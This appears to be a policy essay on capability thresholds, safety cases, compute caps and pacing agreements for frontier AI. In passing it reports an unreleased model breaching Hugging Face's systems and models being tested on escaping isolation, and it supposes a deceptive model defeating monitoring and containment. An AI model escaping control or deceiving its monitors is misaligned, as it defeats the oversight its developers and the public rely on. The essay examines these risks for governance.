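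Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that it might withdraw key commitments if its competitors had not made similar ones, which weakens the charge that it broke its word. But a company that reserves the right to abandon a limit when competition becomes intense has promised very little, because that is when the limit would matter. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

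Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to demand outside review of risk reports. In July it narrowed the threshold for automated research, which it admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic no longer counts the threshold as crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown in progress from other sources, however large the slowdown. Companies deserve suspicion when they rewrite a limit they are approaching, but this change did not let Anthropic avoid the threshold, because it announced four months later that it had met the narrower version.

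Public goals have also had some effect. Anthropic promised that by January 2027 it would develop an internal method of finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, and that the method would match the outside experts it pays to do the same. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company finished almost three months early. However, the company itself set the goal, judged that it had met it, and then removed it from the list.

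Anthropic's revision of its policy is stronger evidence against limits that one company sets alone than against fixed limits in general. A government would have as much trouble with ambiguous tests as a company would, but such tests didn't stop the old policy from working when safeguards were affordable. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards as a precaution, including filters that block requests about biological weapons. It says this was feasible at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. In the revision, Anthropic abandoned its promise to accept much larger costs while its competitors did not.

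A law that applied to every company would remove that reason for retreat, at least within one country, and it would be harder to change. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval, after consulting the trust, to rewrite its policy. When the EPA tried to abandon its soot limit, it had to justify the decision in court, and it lost. But Anthropic's retreat can't show that a legal threshold at the higher levels would have worked, since the company withdrew its promise before anyone had defined most of those levels. A legislature would still have to decide what ability should trigger security requirements that may not yet be achievable.

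### A secret threshold and an improvised ban

The US government's own capability threshold is the classified one in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop the tests and the voluntary programme of access before release, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The final order allows 30 days for review. An earlier draft allowed 90, but President Trump withdrew it in May over concerns about competition with China, according to Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations.

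Ferren reads the order as an attempt to give defenders a head start by letting them use a powerful model to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. That is a clear purpose by which to judge a threshold. If defenders need 30 days to repair what a model finds, the threshold should catch models that find serious flaws faster than defenders normally repair them. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't tell whether it catches those models.

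In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, the security executive Collin Hogue-Spears calls voluntary review the "legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress. That may be true of a general review system, but ten days later the government used export controls to halt Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without needing a new law.

A published threshold based only on capability might not have helped in that case, because the complaint was that users could bypass the models' safeguards, not that the models were too capable. A useful rule would also have needed a standard for how well safeguards must hold up once a model is capable enough to need them. If the government had published one, Anthropic could have tested the safeguards against it before launch, and the government would have had a definite condition for lifting the ban. Instead, the government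 lifted the ban in return for Anthropic's vague promise to look for security risks and deal with them.

The table compares these approaches with two kinds of published threshold.

| Approach | Can a developer plan for it? | Can outsiders dispute it? | Can a developer train a model to pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret threshold | Only if officials share details privately | No | Hardly |
| Case-by-case ban | No | Only afterwards, if officials give reasons | No |
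| Published threshold, secret tests | Mostly | Yes, except for the test results | Hardly |
| Published threshold and tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them, or add safeguards that worked only for those questions. Attackers could also learn from the questions which weaknesses worry the government most. These are reasons to keep the tests secret but not the threshold, and US export rules for encryption already separate the two.

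Secrecy also makes it easy for officials to change the threshold without admitting it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that classification gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its reviews without public notice or consultation. The government could lower the threshold for a company it disliked, or raise it for one with powerful friends, and outsiders could not prove it. While the review is voluntary, a company can protect itself by declining to take part. If Congress made it compulsory, the case for publishing the threshold would be much stronger.

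An ad hoc decision is the hardest to plan for, but it lets officials respond to a danger no one anticipated. A good law would keep an emergency power for such cases and limit how long officials could use it without publishing their reasons. The ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so a 30-day limit would not have prevented it. The government would have had to publish its reasons only if the ban had continued past the limit.

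### Safety cases instead of a line

Companies have begun to rely less on capability thresholds and more on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that the risk from a system is acceptable. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because the behaviour of each more capable generation of models is hard to predict.

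OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company expands access to a model in stages, from a sealed research environment to employees and finally to the public. Before each stage, OpenAI reviews whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it will have access to. At the research stage, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be confident of the model's intentions. It has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the isolated system. At later stages, it relies more on evidence that the model is well behaved.

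A capability threshold on release would have missed the incident that led to many of these changes. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in July an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A safety case can cover training as well as release, and can account for safeguards, the model's behaviour and its users. It can also stop a model for reasons that no capability threshold covers. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

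A plausible safety case can hide a bad assumption. Suppose a developer claims that a model can do serious damage only if isolation, monitoring and the model's own good behaviour all fail, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in 1,000. But if there is also a 2% chance that the model is deceptive enough to defeat all three together, the total is about 2.1%, or 21 times the developer's estimate, and a reviewer who checked each protection separately would miss the error.

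Without a risk threshold like aviation's, it is also hard to say how good the argument has to be, and phrases such as "sufficiently minimised" and "a strong argument" leave the decision to whoever reads the case. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations that the leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another senior employee have the final say on most risk reports. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly finds that Google DeepMind's policy still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

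A safety case uses more of the evidence than a fixed threshold does, but it gives a company more room to persuade itself that its model is safe. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model can usually write a long argument for releasing it. Refusing to release a model that has failed a test is much easier when the rule was written beforehand.

The companies themselves see a need for outside judges. Anthropic says in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are adequate. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that company frameworks may need to become mandatory standards involving auditors, governments or international bodies. OpenAI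 also says it wants to work with Congress on mandatory national rules based on capability.

A law could combine the two methods by using a capability threshold to determine when a developer must submit a safety case and letting a regulator decide whether to accept it. The threshold could then be low and fairly crude, like a compute filter for testing. A few results could still trigger a fixed response regardless of the rest of the safety case. For instance, if a model escaped from its test environment, the developer would have to stop training until the regulator had approved a new safety case. Companies would keep most of the flexibility they want, but the law would remove the decisions they are least likely to make well under pressure.

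## Caps on AI training and the problem of getting rivals to keep them

If the danger is that some developer will train a model nobody can control, stopping one company may only change which company trains it. People who want a cap on training therefore have to explain why competing companies and governments would all keep to it.

### Why a shared line can be worth more than a better one

Thomas Schelling's focal points, which help explain the appeal of 2°C, also apply to war. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he considered why enemies still observe some limits during a war, such as not using poison gas. Both sides can recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would leave them arguing over how much, where and against whom. Neither army could tell whether the other was following a rule that allowed gas only where it did little harm, even if such a rule might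 look better in theory.

The same problem comes up in a game with invented figures. Two AI developers decide each year whether to hold back or train a much larger model. If both hold back, each earns $3 billion. If only one trains the larger model, it earns $5 billion and the other earns nothing. If both train it, each earns $1 billion after subtracting its share of the expected damage. In a single year, each developer earns more by training the larger model whatever the other does, so both train it and earn $1 billion each instead of $3 billion.

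Now suppose the developers play every year and value next year's money at 80% of this year's. Each holds back until it believes the other has crossed a limit, and then both race permanently. If the limit is an amount of compute that inspectors can check, holding back earns $3 billion every year, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = $15 billion. Crossing the limit earns $5 billion this year and $1 billion in every later year, which is worth 5 + 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = $9 billion, so neither developer has a reason to cross.

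Suppose instead that the limit is "no dangerously large models". Each year there is a one-in-five chance that one developer wrongly concludes the other has crossed it, and a real breach goes unnoticed half the time. Holding back is now worth $10.6 billion, because a misunderstanding will probably end the deal within a few years. Cheating for a year is worth $11.2 billion, so the deal fails. It would fail even if the vague limit matched the danger better and each developer therefore earned $3.3 billion a year under it instead of $3 billion, because cheating would then be worth $11.6 billion and holding back $11.4 billion.

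A visible limit makes restraint possible in this game wherever the limit is set, provided that both developers gain from keeping it. It doesn't guarantee restraint, because if each developer expects the other to race from the start, both will race.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives another reason to fix a limit in advance. Its example is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. The government can announce that it will never pay for flood defences, but once the houses are there, protecting them is the best choice, and people who foresee this will build. The government ends up paying to protect houses it didn't want, even though each of its decisions was the best available at the time.

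An AI regulator who maximises expected welfare case by case could have the same problem. Suppose a company can spend $5 billion to train a model that will bring in $6 billion and cause $3 billion of expected harm to other people. Training and releasing the model would leave society $2 billion worse off. But once the company has spent the $5 billion, releasing the model adds $3 billion of welfare, so the regulator should approve it. The company can predict this and will train the model for its $1 billion profit. A cap that the regulator had no power to waive would have deterred the company from training it.

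That works only if the company believes the cap will last. A company can revise its own promise, as Anthropic did with its policy, while a law is harder to undo because Congress would have to repeal it. But a cap nobody can waive will also block the occasional model that ought to go ahead.

### Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how groups behave when they have to cooperate to avoid a disaster. They put students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each group member €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

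In the first of four treatments, the students knew both the size of the loss and the danger point. In the second, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the fourth, both were uncertain. Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the danger point, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When they didn't know the danger point, cooperation collapsed and hardly any groups avoided the loss.

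The payoffs explain why. If the danger point is 150 and the group is about to reach it exactly, a student who withholds a €1 chip saves €0.95 and loses €15. If the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, much less than the €0.95 the chip costs. It is also worth a total of €1.35 to the other nine students, so the group would gain if someone bought the chip, but no student has a financial reason to buy it.

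In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range around 150. Groups often avoided the disaster when the range was narrower than a certain width, and almost never did when it was wider. With the payoffs above, buying a €1 chip pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips, so narrowing it from 100 chips to 50 would give nobody a reason to buy one.

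This is discouraging for AI, where experts can't estimate the danger point to within a factor of ten. Research that halved the uncertainty might not make rivals any more likely to cooperate.

### Can an agreed line replace an unknown one?

If nobody knows where the danger begins, rivals could agree on an artificial line and treat it as the danger point. The experiments give some evidence that this would not work. Groups could propose a target before playing, but under uncertainty they still contributed much less than they needed to be safe. Crossing a real danger point harms everyone who crosses it, whereas missing an agreed target brings no penalty unless the other members respond.

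The students played once and could not punish each other, whereas AI developers deal with each other every year, and there are fewer of them. If two players shared the total loss that ten shared in the experiment, a €1 chip would bring its buyer €0.75 in reduced risk and €0.25 in direct payments, which together equal its price. However, AI companies would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe, so their position may be closer to that of a student in a group of ten, or worse.

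Arms control is a more hopeful example. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The limit was artificial, since it didn't mark a point where a new danger began, but each country could count the other's missiles and respond if it cheated. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after relations collapsed over Ukraine. Dario Amodei has compared limits on AI to the Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction and left each country with a deterrent, according to DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility*. An artificial line can therefore replace an unknown one if rivals can see each other cross it and are willing to respond.

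### Proposed caps on training compute

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals for international caps on training compute. The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. For comparison, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

| Proposal | Cap (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 | Rules that start below the cap |
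|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | One twentieth | Monitoring from 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Half | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 50 times | Licensing from 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 50 times | Licensing from 10^25 |

Scher and colleagues want to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and they chose their cap mainly for safety. It is low enough to forbid companies from training models like those people have used for years, which leaves a wide margin for error and for better training methods. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues took 10^25 from existing regulatory proposals. They call it an initial ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny" if crossed. That sounds more like a trigger than a cap, although Koopmanschap and Barten count it as a cap.

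Miotti and Aguirre also aim to stop superintelligence, but their cap of 10^27 operations was above every known model when they proposed it in 2025. They rely on licences to control models below the cap. Miotti's group would also limit processing speed to 10^19 operations a second. If that limit applies to a single data centre, it is the stricter of the two, because a data centre running at that speed would take more than three years to perform 10^27 operations.

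The thousandfold difference matters less than who can lower the cap and how quickly. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 in less than seven years. A cap of 10^27 that nobody lowered would eventually allow everything that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

10^25 FLOP has an advantage as a focal point because EU law already uses it. But companies accepted it as a trigger for paperwork and tests, and they would fight it much harder as a cap.

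### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

Other proposals cap abilities or uses instead of compute. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Even some opponents of compute caps accept such narrow limits. The physicist Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, rejects general limits on AI development but suggests international agreements against using AI to design biological weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. These uses have few benefits, so countries would lose little by giving them up.

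Red lines on uses are easy to understand but hard to check before someone breaks them, because the same model may help design both a weapon and a vaccine. A red line on what a model is able to do, such as copy itself to other computers without permission, is easier to test for. But the model has to exist before anyone can test it, and by then someone may already have stolen it.

A ban on superintelligence would go further. A public statement in October 2025 called for a ban until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and strong public support for building it. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would make the ban permanent. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI policy, expects "ban superintelligence" to become the main slogan if a serious accident turns the public against the industry, because it is simple to explain.

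A ban on superintelligence is a good focal point for voters, but inspectors would struggle to check it because there is no agreed test for superintelligence. The word has also become less precise. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may become. Such limits would require even finer measurement than a ban. Inspectors can check a compute cap, but few voters know what 10^25 means. A treaty could state the ban as its aim and make a compute cap the rule countries must follow.

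### The debate over pacing the frontier

The July letter from AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes the problem in the two-developer game. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories call for an international effort to develop such tools, not for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that the signatories disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

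*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of the time. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

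*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

The White House accord that followed on 29 September sets no limit on pace. It asks companies for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms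 as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. The accord by itself gives no company a reason to expect its rivals to slow down, but the outside auditors could be useful if companies later agree on a cap, because someone would have to check that they keep to it.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), covering risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits and pacing. The most specific proposal is a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new model to improve the next one, except for narrow safety work. The fifth principle would let authorities stop the training or use of very capable models that failed to meet safety standards, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026).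 Anthropic has started a 14-day waiting period of its own and delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks.

A waiting period has the advantage of restricting companies most when progress is fastest. Suppose a company needs a year to build each generation of models and can't start on the next one while it waits. A 60-day wait lengthens the cycle from 12 months to 14. If AI shortens the work to one month, the same wait triples the cycle to three months, so the company produces four generations a year instead of 12. But a company could respond by making each generation a bigger step, or by arguing about which work counts as safety research. Evaluators inside the company would have to settle such arguments quickly.

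Critics object to the proposals for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, opposes letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A limit on progress can protect whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants stronger limits and suspects that a reluctant company could easily game the required risk reports. He also asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei worries that authoritarian states would get ahead, but that is a much weaker argument against a pause that binds everyone than against pausing alone.

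### Competition law

Rivals who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Competition authorities exist partly to stop companies from agreeing to produce less, and companies that promise each other not to train larger models are agreeing not to improve a product. Amodei describes some forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and says they would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both can be right, because a company may always slow down by itself but takes on legal risk when it makes slowing down conditional on a rival doing the same.

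Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, has examined the question under Article 101 of the EU treaty, which forbids agreements that restrict competition. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they do not make it harder for new companies to enter the market or grow. He does not extend this to coordination meant to limit output or protect established companies. By this reasoning, shared tests for biological risks are probably lawful, but a joint cap on training compute is much harder to defend because it limits output directly.

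A safety motive may not protect an agreement between companies from US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that companies cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Congress could exempt AI safety agreements, or it could impose the cap by law so that companies wouldn't need an agreement. Imposing the cap by law is simpler, and it also answers Karpf's objection because the companies would no longer choose the limit themselves.

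### Can anyone check a cap?

Koonin thinks verification is the main obstacle. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and uranium, but an AI data centre looks like any other, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. For example, he says someone could train a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers, and an outsider could not tell the work from weather forecasting.

The model of that size in the earlier compute example used about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would break the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues but is far below 10^27. The strength of Koonin's objection therefore depends on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres with at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. Data centres of that size use about 10 megawatts and need large cooling plants. A site with 1,000 chips has the same cooling equipment as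 a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The table shows how long sites of each size would need to reach each cap if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice.

| Cap (FLOP) | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10^25 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |

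A strict cap leaves more room for error about the danger but is much easier to break in secret. Inspectors can ignore every site too small for satellites to find if the cap is 10^27, but at 10^24 they have to find sites that look like ordinary offices. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring any cluster of more than about 16 H100s, which requires knowing where almost every chip is. A cluster of that size would need five years to reach their cap.

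Supporters of caps reply that the chips are easier to track than Koonin suggests. Only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, one company manufactures almost all of those chips, and three make the fast memory they need. Belfield points out that each of the controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers, so the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Governments could register new chips at the factory and send them only to monitored sites.

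Existing chips are harder to track. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, researchers have traced 15.7 million to their owners. Many of the others belong to known countries or smaller companies, but perhaps a million remain unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that a government trying to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed. With 100,000 chips, it could exceed even the 10^27 cap in about ten months. A cap could therefore stop companies and probably most governments from secretly training the largest models, but a determined major power could still do so.

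### Defection and lost benefits

Koonin's second objection is that countries abandon agreements once they become burdensome. He compares AI to climate policy, where results have fallen far short of promises, and thinks AI will be harder because it also brings military power. Democracies would comply openly, but authoritarian states might not. Alberto reports that China's state media have already described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold the country back and preserve American dominance. Companies face the same temptation. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid problems with the 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

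Belfield proposes that only countries that accept inspections be allowed to buy advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to join and stay. This should work well on countries that can't make the chips themselves, but it will work less well on China as its own industry improves. Amodei also argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. That is plausible if both sides slow down, or if one side is far enough ahead to spare the time. When two rivals are nearly level and one suspects the other of cheating, even a few months may seem too much to lose.

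The third objection is that a cap would deprive people of AI's benefits. Koonin expects doctors, farmers and software developers to oppose any long restriction, because AI will already be helping them. But a cap on training would not take away the models they use, and companies could keep adapting those models to medicine or farming. People would lose the extra value of more capable AI, which researchers try to estimate with welfare models of delay. That loss would be serious for someone whose disease only a better model could help to cure.

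His political prediction also looks doubtful at the moment. Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. People may change their minds when they first hear that a cancer drug has been delayed. Public support also hasn't led to a law so far. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so by Wiblin's figures for the new Congress, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives.

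Koonin would instead focus on defence, by protecting infrastructure and funding research into how models work. He would also require transparency from American companies and try to keep the United States ahead. Most supporters of caps also want the defences and the research, but they disagree with him about the lead. A lead helps if the danger comes from other people's AI, but offers little protection if the leading developer loses control of its own.

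### When weak safety rules backfire

Governments that can't agree on a strict limit may settle for a weak one, and under some conditions a weak rule is worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for users such as hospitals. Each can pay to improve the product's performance and safety, and they share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety.

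As a hypothetical example, suppose that without regulation the developer brings safety to 4 and the specialist raises it to 6. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 5, the developer can save money by stopping at 2, because it knows the specialist has to make up the difference. The product then reaches the hospital with a safety level of 5, lower than it would have been without the rule.

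This happens in the model only when the required level is no higher than the companies would have reached anyway. It can happen when the rule applies to the specialist alone or to both companies, but not when it applies to the developer alone. Laufer and colleagues prove the result for cases where costs rise with the square of investment and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. Some of these cases also require that spending on performance doesn't make safety much more expensive.

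A cap on training applies to the general developer, so this model gives little reason to expect it to backfire. The warning is more relevant to governments that regulate only the companies using developers' AI models. In the model, strong enough requirements on both companies can also leave both better off, because each can invest in safety without worrying that the other will take advantage. AI companies say they need this kind of commitment from the government. However, the model is about a supplier and its customer, and two rival developers have less reason to want each other to succeed.

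### What happens when a cap lifts

A temporary cap may only postpone the danger and then release it all at once. If the largest training runs would otherwise have doubled in size every six months, companies coming out of a two-year cap could have enough chips for a training run 16 times as large as the last one. Society would then have less warning than if there had been no cap, because it would have no models of intermediate size to learn from.

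The size of the jump depends on what companies do in the meantime. They might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, though they would still want many to run existing models. The proposals by Scher et al. and Al Ramiah et al. both include limits on chip production, which would reduce the stockpile but seriously harm everyone else who needs chips. Better training methods would add less to the jump, because companies could already use them in models below the cap.

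Governments could instead raise the cap in steps. If they doubled it every 60 days and required tests each time, companies would reach the 16-fold increase in eight months, and testers would see a model of each size before companies trained the next. The original agreement has to include the schedule, because near the end of a cap every developer will have chips waiting and a reason to demand that the government lift the whole limit immediately. The government that Kydland and Prescott describe couldn't resist this pressure.
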